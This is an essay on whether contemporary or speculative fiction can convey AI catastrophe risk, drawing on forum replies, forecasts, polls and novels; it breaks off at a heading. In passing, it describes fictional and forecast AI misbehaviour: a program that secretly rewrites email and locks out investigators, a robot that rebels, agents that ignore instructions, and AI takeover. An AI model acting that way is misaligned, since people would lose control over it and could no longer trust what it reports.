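# Contemporary Fiction and Speculative Fiction as Ways to Convey AI Risk to the Public

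## The question and the 2022 exchange that posed it

Stories about artificial intelligence (AI) turning against people are much older than today's chatbots and software agents. Some AI researchers now consider a version of that outcome a real possibility. They worry about an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Because nobody has seen such an event, people who want the public to take the risk seriously have to describe it, and some have turned to fiction.

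A writer who wants to convey AI risk through fiction can choose between contemporary and speculative fiction. Contemporary fiction is set in the world at the time of writing and includes only existing technology. Speculative fiction, which includes science fiction, depends on something that has not happened or does not exist. If an AI catastrophe were only a few years away, the last year before it might look much like the present, and a novel about that year might read like contemporary fiction, even though a story about AI destroying humanity would seem to be speculative.

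This possibility came up in a short internet forum discussion in October 2022, when Luca Petrolati asked whether users knew of a novel set in a plausible version of the world, a year or so before AI ends humanity "as we currently understand the term". Petrolati wanted something close to hard science fiction, the branch of the genre that keeps to known science, that would follow "actual human characters" and explore what living in such a world feels like. Petrolati mentioned a well-known doom scenario by the essayist Gwern Branwen as an example of something more technical than the book needed to be, and said that even rough drafts would be valuable.

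The forum was LessWrong, a website and community for people who want to reason better and hold more accurate beliefs. It grew out of the writings of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and many of its members joined the effort to make powerful AI safe years before the subject reached the news. Petrolati therefore did not have to argue that AI might end humanity, and nobody who answered disputed it. The general public had little reason to assume this at the time, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the following month.

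### Four answers

Daniel Kokotajlo named William Hertling's 2011 novel *Avogadro Corp*. He thought it read like a Hollywood action film and was not great literature, but he found it prescient for its date and more realistic than anything else he had come across. Kokotajlo is a forecaster who, according to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that tries to predict the course of AI.

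The novel follows David Ryan, a developer at an internet company that closely resembles Google. Ryan's team has built ELOPe, a program that rewords emails to make them more persuasive and adapts each suggestion to the recipient's earlier correspondence. The rest of this summary draws on a 2014 review on the website Fourmilab. ELOPe works even on team members who know it has altered the text they are reading, but it uses so much computing power that a manager threatens to remove it from the servers. Ryan secretly lets the program read all of the company's internal email and change it in the project's favour. Before long the project has 5,000 extra servers, and employees who look into it too closely lose access to their accounts. A technophobe who keeps his records on paper pieces the story together.

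The review praises the book for capturing what it is like to work at a technology company. The book does not closely match Petrolati's request, because its characters are mostly insiders. The story also does not end with the end of humanity, since Hertling went on to write a sequel.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of technical staff at the AI company Anthropic who posts in a personal capacity, proposed two ways to get a book but did not name one. First, he said the end might come so soon that the world before it would be "very much like right now", in which case "any contemporary fiction could do". Second, he started from the saying that the future is already here but unevenly distributed. A writer could take something that already exists in one place or group and extend it to everyone, a method known as extrapolation, and the result could be credible as long as the story stayed away from AI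 labs. *Avogadro Corp* would fail or nearly fail that last condition.

Hatfield-Dodds then added that both suggestions depend on timelines, which are estimates of how long it will take AI to match or exceed the best human experts. On short timelines, a novelist can more or less describe the present. On longer ones, the novelist would first have to forecast AI research and its uses correctly "right up to the end", which most people consider very hard. The strength of the case from short timelines depends on more than the date, and Hatfield-Dodds wrote only that the end *might* be that close.

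The demand for an accurate forecast looks too strict. Petrolati had asked for a plausible world, which need not be the one that comes about. Kokotajlo made a related point about his own predictions in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He said that a fully developed story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that its author is certain to get many things wrong. He still thought the exercise worthwhile. Writing out every step can show that an outcome that sounded absurd is coherent, or that one that sounded reasonable has gaps.

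The two remaining answers were older works of science fiction. One was Simon Funk's *After Life*, a novel by an AI researcher about uploading a human mind to a computer. The person who suggested it said the book has several flashbacks to the world before humanity's end, although these cover more than a year, and called it one of the more hopeful stories of its type. Its premise fits Petrolati's qualification about what "humanity" currently means, because people who continue as software have not simply died. The other was William Gibson's Sprawl trilogy, which began in 1984 with *Neuromancer*, in which a powerful AI recruits a hacker for a heist. The person who suggested the trilogy conceded that it was not quite hard science fiction.

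Nobody produced a novel that fully matched the description. Four replies on one forum are too few to represent literature as a whole, but critics had noticed a similar gap. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Near Future* entry, realistic speculative fiction about the near future is scarce because it is "too frightening to be popular". On this account, readers who enjoy fear prefer ghosts and monsters, which have no bearing on how they will have to live. The entry cites no sales figures or reader surveys. Its judgement is probably about thirty years old, because it treats novels from 1988 and 1990 as recent, although it was last updated in 2023. A more recent, partial counterexample is *AI 2027*, a frightening account by Kokotajlo and colleagues of the next few years of AI. Rodriguez reports that about a million people visited its webpage within weeks of publication. Fear evidently did not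 keep those people away, though visiting a free webpage takes less commitment than buying a novel.

### From depicting the last year to informing the public

The exchange was about how to depict life before the end. Petrolati did not ask for a book that would warn people, and no one claimed in the four answers that the suggestions would change what readers believe about AI. Using such fiction to inform the public is a further goal that needs a different kind of evidence. A novel could capture the mood of humanity's last year exactly without giving readers any idea that AI was dangerous, while a clumsy one with an implausible plot could still prompt them to learn more.

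In *AI Fables*, a post from March 2023, a fiction writer using the name Bard takes that further step and asks which ideas about AI a story might communicate. Bard wanted to give readers small working ideas from which they could reach their own conclusions, rather than tell them what to think. One such idea is that an AI system may think in ways quite unlike a human being. Bard argues that a factual sentence can state this, but a story in which people encounter such a mind can give readers an intuition for it. The post offers this as a reason to write stories and reports no test of whether they work.

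A reply by Damon Sasi, who had helped develop the ideas in the post, came close to Petrolati's request. Sasi wanted at least one story about a character who faces a problem that threatens the world "while still mostly going about a day-to-day life". Protagonists with such a problem usually fight it throughout the story. Real people who work on preventing nuclear winter or dangerous AI spend most of their time among others who are not especially concerned and may find them odd for worrying. Sasi hoped readers would absorb what it is like to be such a person and have a model for how to act. This purpose goes beyond depiction, though it concerns courage and coping as much as knowledge of AI.

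### What counts as speculative

Critics disagree about what "speculative fiction" means, and the literary scholar Marek Oziewicz, in *Speculative Fiction* (2017), distinguishes three uses. Robert Heinlein coined the term in 1941 for science fiction about how people act in new situations created by science or technology, as opposed to stories about gadgets. From the late 1980s, Margaret Atwood applied it to her own dystopian novels because she thought their events could really happen, and she kept "science fiction" for stories about things that could not, such as an invasion from Mars. Oziewicz finds her distinction unpersuasive, since most definitions of science fiction already require the central invention to be scientifically possible. The third use is the broadest and covers every genre that deliberately departs from "consensus reality", including fantasy and horror.

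The definition at the start of this section is closest to the third use. It covers ghosts as well as robots, although only the robots matter for AI risk. All fiction invents something, but a novel about a schoolteacher who never lived is still contemporary fiction, because schools and teachers exist and the reader does not have to accept anything new about the world. Oziewicz treats speculative fiction as a category with degrees of membership, where some books are typical examples and others are borderline. The boundary also moves as technology changes. A program that drafts persuasive emails was an invention in 2011 and is an ordinary office tool in 2026. The date of writing decides the category, so *Avogadro Corp* remains speculative fiction.

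Near-future fiction is the kind of speculative fiction closest to contemporary fiction. It is set a few years ahead, in a world readers recognise. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *near-future* entry describes a future similar to a contemporary setting, with "only moderate differences in technology". Much of the fiction people propose for conveying AI risk is of this type, including some that its admirers say is about the present.

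### Setting, technology, harm and label

Arguments about contemporary and speculative fiction tend to merge four choices that a writer can make separately: when the story takes place, what technology exists in it, which harm it shows, and what its author or publisher calls it. In an invented example, Ruth draws up the nurses' shifts at a city hospital, using a software assistant that does most of the work for her. Similar assistants are already on the market. One weekend it leaves a ward short of staff, nobody checks, and a patient dies. The story takes place this year, and the cover says "a novel". All four choices make this contemporary fiction.

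Suppose first that only the date changes. Ruth now works in 2032, the hospital has merged with a rival, and the assistant is the same product, six years older. The story is now speculative because 2032 has not happened, but it contains no new technology. Gwern's doom scenario is similar. *Clippy²*, a discussion of it on a Fourmilab forum, explains that the story takes place at an unspecified future time but relies on neural networks and computing power that existed when Gwern wrote it in 2022. Gwern's stated aim was to "defamiliarize" that year's machine learning, making it look strange again to people who had grown used to it. The dictionary's definition of near-future fiction combines a later date with slightly different technology, but a writer can use one without the other.

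Conversely, a story can keep Ruth in the present but give her assistant an ability that no software has, such as writing a message that persuades anyone who reads it. *Avogadro Corp* roughly follows this plan, placing one invented program inside a familiar kind of company. Readers may well feel that such a book is about their own world, but it is still speculative fiction by definition, and a critic who doubts the danger can say that the plot works because of the invented program.

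The choice of harm matters most. People already know about deaths on understaffed wards. The footnotes to *AI Fables* distinguish extinction "or something equally bad" from awful but more mundane catastrophes, and the harm in Ruth's story as first told is smaller than either. If the assistant and others like it go on to take control of the hospital, then the power supply, and finally everything else, the story shows an AI catastrophe. Because no such thing has happened, the story is then speculative, regardless of when it is set or how ordinary the software is. A writer who wants to stay within contemporary fiction has to end the story earlier, perhaps on the last quiet evening. Hatfield-Dodds's first suggestion allows such a novel, but the text might not tell the reader that the evening is the last quiet one, so a foreword or the publicity might have to do so.

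A publisher could sell Ruth's story as a thriller, science fiction or a literary novel without changing a word. Hertling markets *Avogadro Corp* as a techno-thriller, while the investor Brad Feld, in an endorsement on the same page, presents it as evidence that "science fiction is becoming science fact". Atwood's quarrel over terms was also partly about labels. But authors do not fully control how readers take a book, even when they say they are not writing fiction.

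*AI 2027* is a dated, step-by-step account of a possible future, written as a forecast but read by many people partly as a story. In it, AI matches human abilities across the board by 2027 and takes over by 2030. Kokotajlo (2021) had earlier explained in *What 2026 looks like* how he thought this kind of writing should differ from ordinary storytelling. Most authors, he wrote, work backwards from an ending they have already chosen, whereas real events unfold forwards and are not arranged to entertain anyone or win an argument. For both documents he therefore started from the present and guessed one period at a time. Many readers of *AI 2027* were unmoved by this difference. Collier, who thought parts of it felt like science fiction, recalled that a common response was to ask why anyone should trust "a sci-fi story".

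## The argument that fiction set today is enough

Hatfield-Dodds gave one sentence to the idea that "any contemporary fiction could do" and did not defend it. Spelled out, the reasoning has three steps:

1. An AI catastrophe may come within a few years.
2. Daily life may change little before it comes.
3. A faithful picture of life today may therefore also be a faithful picture of humanity's last year.

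If all this holds, a novelist who wants to write about the last year can write about the present. Anyone who recommends contemporary fiction as a way to convey AI risk must also assume that readers who see the last year faithfully described will grasp the danger in it.

### What a novelist gains by staying in the present

A novel set in the present contains no invented technology for readers to disbelieve. A sceptic can dismiss *Avogadro Corp* because no email program is as persuasive as ELOPe, much as many people dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction. But a sceptic can't deny that chatbots, scheduling software and redundancies exist, and so has to argue about where they might lead, which is the argument that people worried about AI want to have.

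The characters are familiar too, since they have jobs and families like the reader's own. This need not make the subject dull. Electric Literature's *10 Realist Novels That Integrate Futuristic Topics* is an essay by the novelist who wrote *Sike*, in which a young man turns to an AI psychotherapist for help with his relationships. The essayist complains that "there is too much future, today" for the realism of earlier decades, and prefers to treat a new technology as one subject among several, alongside love and rap music. Samantha Harvey's *Orbital*, one of the essay's examples, follows six astronauts through a day on the International Space Station and invents nothing about space travel. The astronauts find their situation mundane, and the essayist thinks this plainness makes space exciting again.

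Finally, a novelist writing about the present does not have to predict the future. Kokotajlo accepts that anyone who writes a detailed scenario will make many mistakes, but a novelist who wants to know what a hospital is like in 2026 can visit one. There is also plenty of material. According to Brooklyn Eagle's *Fiction writers fear the rise of AI*, by 2023 a growing number of authors "only need to follow the news to imagine a world upended".

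### How soon a catastrophe might come

Timelines for advanced AI in late 2026 differ by more than a decade, but even the longer ones allow some chance that it arrives in the next few years. One of the shortest comes from Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, used to run AI safety work for the US government, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked him how soon superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, might arrive. Christiano gave it about a one-in-three chance within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

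Patel's own estimate is a little longer, though it had recently shortened. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Two weeks later, Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over the whole process of AI research in 2027. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would set off a runaway acceleration of its own development within three years, and thought full automation was as likely as not to happen by 2040.

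In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would work under human supervision, and OpenAI may miss its target, but the date falls in the same few years as the shorter forecasts.

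Most of these figures concern what AI will be able to do, but a catastrophe requires more than ability. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that humans will probably lose control in that time *unless* the companies slow down substantially. Erdil was less worried than Kokotajlo, and not only because they disagreed about the date.

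The claim that a catastrophe *may* come within a few years holds despite this disagreement, because a one-in-ten chance is enough to support it. The disagreement matters more for what a novelist can say about the result. If Erdil's median is right, the last year before full automation will be 2039, and a novel set in 2026 would be as far from that year as a novel set in 2013 is from today.

### Whether daily life stayed the same from 2022 to 2026

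Hatfield-Dodds wrote four years ago that the world before the end might be very much like the present, and enough time has passed to check this roughly. If an AI catastrophe happened at the end of 2026, a novel about ordinary life in October 2022 would have been an attempt to describe humanity's last year a few years in advance.

Much of it would have held up, because people still commute, quarrel with their relatives and wait for hospital appointments. But ChatGPT did not exist in October 2022. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that by February 2026 about half of American adults were using chatbots, and roughly a quarter of all adults were using them every day. In the same month YouGov (2026) reported that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly, so about 40% had tried it without making it a habit.

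How well the novel aged would depend on where its characters worked. Between 62% and 77% of people in higher education, finance, professional services and technology used AI a few times a month, compared with 41% in health care and manufacturing and 33% in retail, according to Gallup figures in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. A story about a shop assistant in 2022 could pass for one about 2026 with few changes, but a story about a lecturer marking essays in 2022 would seem dated because neither the lecturer nor the students would mention a chatbot.

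Conversations about AI have also changed. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. A novelist who wanted to record what a family says about AI over dinner would have had to update the account each year.

The change has been far greater inside the AI companies. According to OpenAI figures cited in Patel's November essay, the top tenth of the company's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The view can be quite different elsewhere, and one reader of the essay who uses AI at work every day objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all".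 Replying on the podcast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) partly agreed, saying that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

This unevenness helps the case for contemporary fiction. If the decisive changes happen in a few laboratories and data centres, almost everyone else could live as usual until very late. Christiano believes that humans could have little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He also doubts that today's institutions would notice things starting to go wrong. A novel about Ruth, the hospital scheduler in the earlier example, might then stay accurate almost to the end, even though one about an engineer at OpenAI would be out of date within months.

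Christiano, however, does not expect a quiet final year. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing very little chance that the transition to superintelligence will happen "in a way that looks smooth". Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, adds that such a fast transition would be rough even if everything went as well as possible. Christiano's worries include theft of the most powerful systems and a painful struggle to slow development. Events like these would be in the news and might affect Ruth's hospital.

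Expecting catastrophe soon is also in tension with expecting little to change first. A short wait leaves less time for daily life to change, but many people expect a short wait because they think AI will speed up its own development, which would bring more change each year. A writer therefore has to consider how likely daily life is to stay much the same if catastrophe comes early. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of catastrophe within three years and, if it does come that soon, a 50% chance that daily life stays much the same until the last few months. There would then be a 15% chance that a story set today also depicts life in the last year before a catastrophe. That is high enough for a novelist who wants a plausible setting, but it would not justify telling readers that the end will look like this.

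### What readers of a novel about 1914 already know

Even if a novel set in 2026 does describe the last year, its readers may see no danger in it.

A novel set in the spring of 1914 shows why. A young man in London gets engaged and plans a September wedding. His sister books a fortnight in Belgium for August. His mother complains about the cost of both. None of them mentions a war, and the author does not need to hint at one, because the reader knows that Britain will be fighting Germany by early August and that many men of the bridegroom's age will die. The holiday booking is ominous because the reader knows that the war happened, roughly when it began, and what it was like.

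A novel about AI set and published in 2026 is like a novel about a family planning its summer, set and published in the spring of 1914. The first readers of the 1914 novel would have seen only a family story. By autumn, the war would have made the same story ominous, but too late to warn anyone. If AI causes human extinction, there will be no later readers to recognize the danger in the 2026 novel.

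Many people in 2026 worry about AI. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A novelist might hope that such readers would bring their sense of danger to the story.

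But people can worry about a possibility without knowing what comes next, and other results suggest that the worry is often slight. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, yet only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters held this view of extinction but did not name AI. The worry also varies with politics, so a novelist could not address the worried as a single general public. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern about that outcome rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals and stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45% and then 44%.

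Readers who do sense danger may also mistake its source. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. In a story about Ruth's understaffed ward, many readers would probably suspect a reckless manager before they suspected the software, and in the story as first told they would be largely right.

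Lakshya Jain, The Argument's political data director, thinks the gap between belief and concern exists because AI's dangers remain theoretical to voters who see no effect in their own lives. A contemporary novel about lives like theirs could perhaps make the danger feel less remote, though the novel would still have to include that danger. Jain's explanation is a pollster's interpretation, not a finding about novels.

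### Two realist novels about AI

Bruce Holsinger's *Culpability* (2025) begins with the Cassidy family riding to a lacrosse tournament in their self-driving car, with Charlie, the teenage son, at the wheel. Another car swerves into their lane, and the collision kills two strangers. The rest of the book is a psychological thriller about secrets and blame in the family, whose mother works on the ethics of AI. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities when the novel came out, so readers can believe the premise without imagining much new technology.

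The accident conveys well how hard it becomes to assign responsibility once software shares a task with a person. Charlie was in the driver's seat, the car was driving, and a stranger's car caused the emergency. Readers can apply that problem to hospitals, courts or armies that use AI, but they would find it harder to get from the collision to an AI catastrophe. Two deaths on a road are a familiar kind of tragedy, and afterwards the authorities can still investigate the crash and take every car of that model off the road. After a permanent loss of human control, nobody could do this. The mother's profession gives the author a natural way to bring up larger fears, but one crash still drives the plot.

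In *The Machine Is Learning* (2020), by the Indian novelist Tanuj Solanki, the main character, Saransh, has to introduce an AI system that will eventually make 556 employees of a life insurance company redundant. The company wants the system because it will cut costs and increase shareholder value. Open Magazine's *Mind and Machine* stresses that Solanki, who works in insurance, is a realist and "isn't a prophet". The review relates Saransh's position to the question the philosopher Hannah Arendt considered at the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, of how far people are to blame for carrying out orders.

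That question bears on AI catastrophe. An engineer who helps build a system that might escape human control, because the employer wants it and a colleague would otherwise do it, is in something like Saransh's position. But the employees in Solanki's novel suffer because the software does what the company bought it for, whereas the catastrophe that Christiano and Kokotajlo fear comes from AI that does *not* do what its makers want. A reader could absorb everything in *The Machine Is Learning* about capitalism and complicity without encountering that idea.

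The same review also discusses Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, in which a man named Charlie Friend buys a humanlike robot, Adam, who is supposed to follow orders but begins to argue and rebel. The novel is set in an alternative 1980s in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing is still alive, so of the two novels, the one about disobedient AI is the speculative one. Two books are weak evidence, and a realist writing in 2026 has more to draw on than Solanki had, since warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news before Quinnipiac's September poll. Such a writer could truthfully include an agent that ignores its instructions. It would take research on readers to find out whether learning about a small harm of this kind makes them more alert to a very large one.

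### Supplying the missing knowledge

A defender of contemporary fiction can accept all of this and reply that supplying the missing knowledge takes very little space. The author can write three hundred pages about the present and put the danger in a prologue or an ending. Whether the book is still contemporary fiction then depends on what the author asserts there.

The author could use a foreword to Ruth's story to give Christiano's estimate and his reasons for it. Ruth could also hear the interview while she makes dinner, or have a brother who works on AI safety and has stopped saving for his pension. The novel would still be contemporary fiction, because the estimate is real and people like the brother exist. Readers would learn that some well-informed people expect a catastrophe, and they could watch Ruth decide whether to believe it. But the story would not show them that the brother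 is right. Some will take him for a crank, as Ruth may, and readers who skip the foreword will miss the estimate.

If the novel opens with the sentence "This was the last spring" and nothing later contradicts it, the reader knows, like the reader of the 1914 novel, that these people have no future and that Ruth's plans for next year will come to nothing. The sentence has this effect because it states as fact something that has not happened, which also makes the book speculative. An ending in which the power fails for good would do the same, as would a prologue by a survivor who finds Ruth's diary in 2031. All three would be borderline cases in Oziewicz's sense.

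The defender may not mind losing the label, since the book keeps familiar people and existing technology. But it loses some of the advantages of a present-day setting. The book now contains a forecast, and if it gives a year, that year will pass. Readers again have something to disbelieve, and it is a much bigger claim than a persuasive email program.

A single sentence also doesn't explain how the world ends. People reading about the spring of 1914 already know about the trenches, but readers told only that this was Ruth's last spring can't connect the end of humanity with the program that draws up her rota, or with anything else in the book. To make that connection, the author would have to describe AI systems doing things that no system has yet done, which means inventing technology after all.

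## Extrapolating from places where the future has already arrived

Hatfield-Dodds's second suggestion, extrapolation, lets a novelist go beyond the present without inventing technology. It draws on a saying from William Gibson, the author of *Neuromancer*, that the future is already here but unevenly distributed.

### Gibson's saying

Gibson can't say when he came up with the line. When Wood asked whether it was his, in *William Gibson on tech, money and access* (2017), he was sure he had said it, possibly in an interview, and admitted to saving his good lines for reuse. *Modern Proverb* (O'Toole, 2010), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the earliest known example in print to the *San Francisco Examiner* of 19 April 1992. The newspaper introduced the line with "As William Gibson put it", so he had presumably used it before. Meyerson Strategy's *Back in 1993,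 ‘cyberspace’ pioneer William Gibson didn’t have an email address* (2016) includes a 1993 recording of him saying it.

The line is partly about inequality. In a 2011 interview with The Paris Review, Gibson said that he mainly notices how technology is distributed, and that poorer people tend to encounter less of the newest technology, except through their phones. But he also applies the idea at very different scales. His examples in Scientific American's *Cities in Fact and Fiction* ranged from electric light seen from orbit to the rewiring of his own 1927 house and a human skeleton with one artificial joint.

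### Three novels about the recent past

Gibson set his novels closer to the present as his career went on. The Sprawl trilogy takes place decades in the future, and his three novels of the 1990s only a few years ahead. *Pattern Recognition*, *Spook Country* and *Zero History*, published between 2003 and 2010, are each set in the year before he wrote them, according to The Paris Review.

In the interview he gave several reasons for the change. He had told people for years that a novel set in the present could affect readers much as his imagined futures did, and eventually he felt obliged to prove it. He also thought the real world had become strange enough. He said a publisher in 1981 would have rejected an accurate description of the world thirty years later as an overloaded science-fiction plot, with its destabilised climate, an epidemic that destroys the immune system, the destruction of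 New York's two tallest buildings, two resulting invasions, and the internet. And he doubted that writers could escape their own time. He said that nobody can know the real future, and that people who extrapolate need "the present to stand on".

Gibson set *Pattern Recognition* in the present. Its heroine, Cayce, searches the internet for the source of some film clips that a scattered group of enthusiasts is obsessed with. Gibson did not think he had ever seen a novel in which a character's emotional life unfolded on a mailing list, but he knew that millions of people already lived partly in this way. He showed that life to readers who were not used to it. He had begun the book before 11 September 2001, and after the attacks almost everything else in the manuscript "dried up and blew away".

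The three novels are borderline cases of contemporary fiction. Gibson did not consider them science fiction, but he said he had tweaked the real world very slightly to make its technology a little imaginary. He compared his method to a friend's story about a woman having electroshock therapy. After each session, the friend drove her to a fish market, where she stared at the day's catch for a long time, her memory not yet back, and finally said, "Wow, they're fish, aren't they!" A novelist who got readers to look at a chatbot that way would be doing something useful, though Gibson was not trying to warn anyone. He told Wood that he did not much hope to prescribe anything, but loved the idea of prompting someone to ask a new question.

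### The method in four steps

Neither Gibson nor Hatfield-Dodds wrote down a procedure. A writer who followed their idea would do roughly this:

1. Find a group that already lives with a capability most people do not have.
2. Record how it changed their lives.
3. Extend it to everyone.
4. Follow ordinary characters through the result.

The second step is reporting, and a careful writer can do it well. The third is much less certain, because a technology that everyone uses can have effects that no early user experienced. Gibson gives the example of the pager, whose inventors never imagined that it would transform drug dealing, or that cities would then remove pay phones to stop dealers from using them. A novelist who interviewed the first doctors to carry pagers would not have learned about these effects.

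The fourth step is to choose how much the characters notice the technology. Gibson wanted readers of *Neuromancer* to find cyberspace, his imagined computer network, overwhelming. He knew at the time that a "colder and truer extrapolation" would have shown characters who scarcely noticed it, just as nobody today is thrilled to telephone London from Vancouver.

Inattentive characters are less of a problem here than in a novel set today. Readers of a story about Ruth's present-day hospital may overlook the scheduling software because they are as used to such software as she is. But if everyone in a story relies on something readers have never lived with, readers are likely to notice it even when the characters don't.

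### A worked example: the hobbyists of decomp.dev

Some video-game enthusiasts decompile old games as a hobby, working backwards from a finished program to source code that people can read. In the strictest form of the hobby, the new code has to produce exactly the same machine code as the original. Lewis says in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that good decompiled code should also look like something a programmer of the period would have written. Lewis lists several practical reasons for decompiling games, but says the most important reason is that it is fun. A moderately sized game used to take a group of active volunteers years.

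Luke Street set up the website decomp.dev in 2024 to track these game decompilation projects. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* describes how each game's percentage meter rose towards 100% as volunteers recreated its functions. Then AI coding agents became able to do much of the work. Street found that models from early 2026 still needed a lot of correction, but that later ones, with human guidance and review, could speed up decompilation considerably. In October 2026 Street announced that the site was closing.

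The headline of *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) attributes the closure to AI having made the work too easy, but Street did not consider AI itself the main problem, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). Outsiders were copying unfinished projects and "finishing" them with AI, often against the wishes of the people who had started them. Others rushed out barely functional PC versions and called them decompilations without understanding the code. The volunteers had wanted above all to learn how the games worked, but the meter had become a "hollow numbers game".

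According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the closure was also only partial, as Street shut the public index and stopped accepting new projects but kept tracking existing ones. Street did not want to ban AI-assisted work, and had neither the energy nor the desire to decide alone what makes a good decompilation and impose that standard on hundreds of projects. The new attention had also brought in some sincere contributors.

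These details matter for the second step because a novelist who had read only Koebler's headline might write about people replaced by a machine. The fuller record suggests a less familiar story, in which people can still do the work they love, and could even do it faster, but the group that gave it meaning falls apart.

The third step is to decide what to extend. Few readers care about decompilation, but many belong to some group that does difficult work together and takes pride in its progress. The writer can imagine strangers with an AI subscription producing passable imitations of all such work, until nobody wants to sort the good from the bad. This has already started elsewhere in software. Koebler reports that AI-written imitations of Adobe and Microsoft Office products appeared in the same week, and that small game developers say people regularly use AI to clone their games.

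For the fourth step, suppose that Owen, a retired electrician, has spent six years helping to decompile a racing game he used to play with his son. One morning he finds that a stranger has "finished" the work overnight. The next year, something similar happens at his daughter's engineering firm, the local newspaper and the college where his neighbour teaches. Hardly anyone loses a job at first, but people stop learning how things work because they get results anyway. When the software that runs the town's drains begins to behave oddly, Owen can't find anyone who understands it.

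### Where the story becomes speculative

The story becomes speculative partway through the third step. Owen's discovery belongs to contemporary fiction, because similar things happened to real hobbyists in 2026, and so would a chapter about a small games studio whose product someone clones. Once the same thing has happened to most of the town's institutions, the story depends on something that has not happened in reality, even if all the technology in it is already on sale.

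A sceptic who accepts the technology can still question whether what happened to the decompilers will happen to everyone else. Decompilation suits AI unusually well because a program can compare each attempt with the original and show exactly where they differ, whereas an engineer designing a new drain has no finished original to compare it with. A careful author would ask what made the first group special before assuming that others will follow. Owen can also take up another hobby or see more of his friends when his project collapses. He might not have those options if the same thing happened to every group at once, and the author could not learn what people would do then by interviewing the decompilers.

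The people running an experiment sometimes say how they would like to extend it. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains that patients upload photographs of their faces and check in weekly. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, doctors review prescriptions after the AI has issued them. After that, oversight becomes even less rigorous. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, would like to offer the service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in using AI to treat urinary tract infections and influenza. The director of the state's AI policy office points to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers.

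A novelist could use these plans to imagine a world where AI prescribes most medicines and few doctors check the prescriptions. No character would need to be wicked or stupid, because each relaxation of oversight would meet a real need and follow a period in which little went wrong. This story would be closer to AI catastrophe than Owen's lost hobby is, because it shows people gradually giving up control. The novelist would also have to explain what happened to the safeguards. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months, is explicitly not an endorsement, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

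### The warning about AI labs

Hatfield-Dodds thought extrapolation could produce credible stories only if they were "not set too close to an AI lab". If the future is unevenly distributed, though, labs are the obvious place to look for it, because their staff use systems that nobody else has. He did not give his reasons for avoiding labs, but there are at least three good ones.

One problem is speed, which can date a realistic novel about a lab within months. Another is secrecy, which interferes with the second step. A novelist can ask hobbyists how AI changed their lives, but lab employees often can't discuss their most advanced work, and companies publish only what they choose to reveal. Third, the author has to forecast AI progress in detail. A scene at a researcher's desk probably depends on what the best model in the world can do that week, while a scene in Owen's kitchen does not.

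Gibson once faced a milder version of this problem. When he began writing science fiction, he had travelled little and felt he had too little first-hand experience to extrapolate from. He invented the Sprawl, a single city stretching from Atlanta to Boston, partly to free himself from "the obligation to authentic detail". A novelist could invent an AI lab for the same reason. Readers could not complain that the real lab was different, but they would have less reason to believe that the story reflected real labs.

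Setting a story away from labs has a drawback too, because it makes it harder to explain a catastrophe that begins with an AI system its makers fail to control. Owen can discover that nobody understands the drainage software, but he is in no position to learn why a more powerful system might work against the people who built it.

### How *Red Heart* deals with the problem

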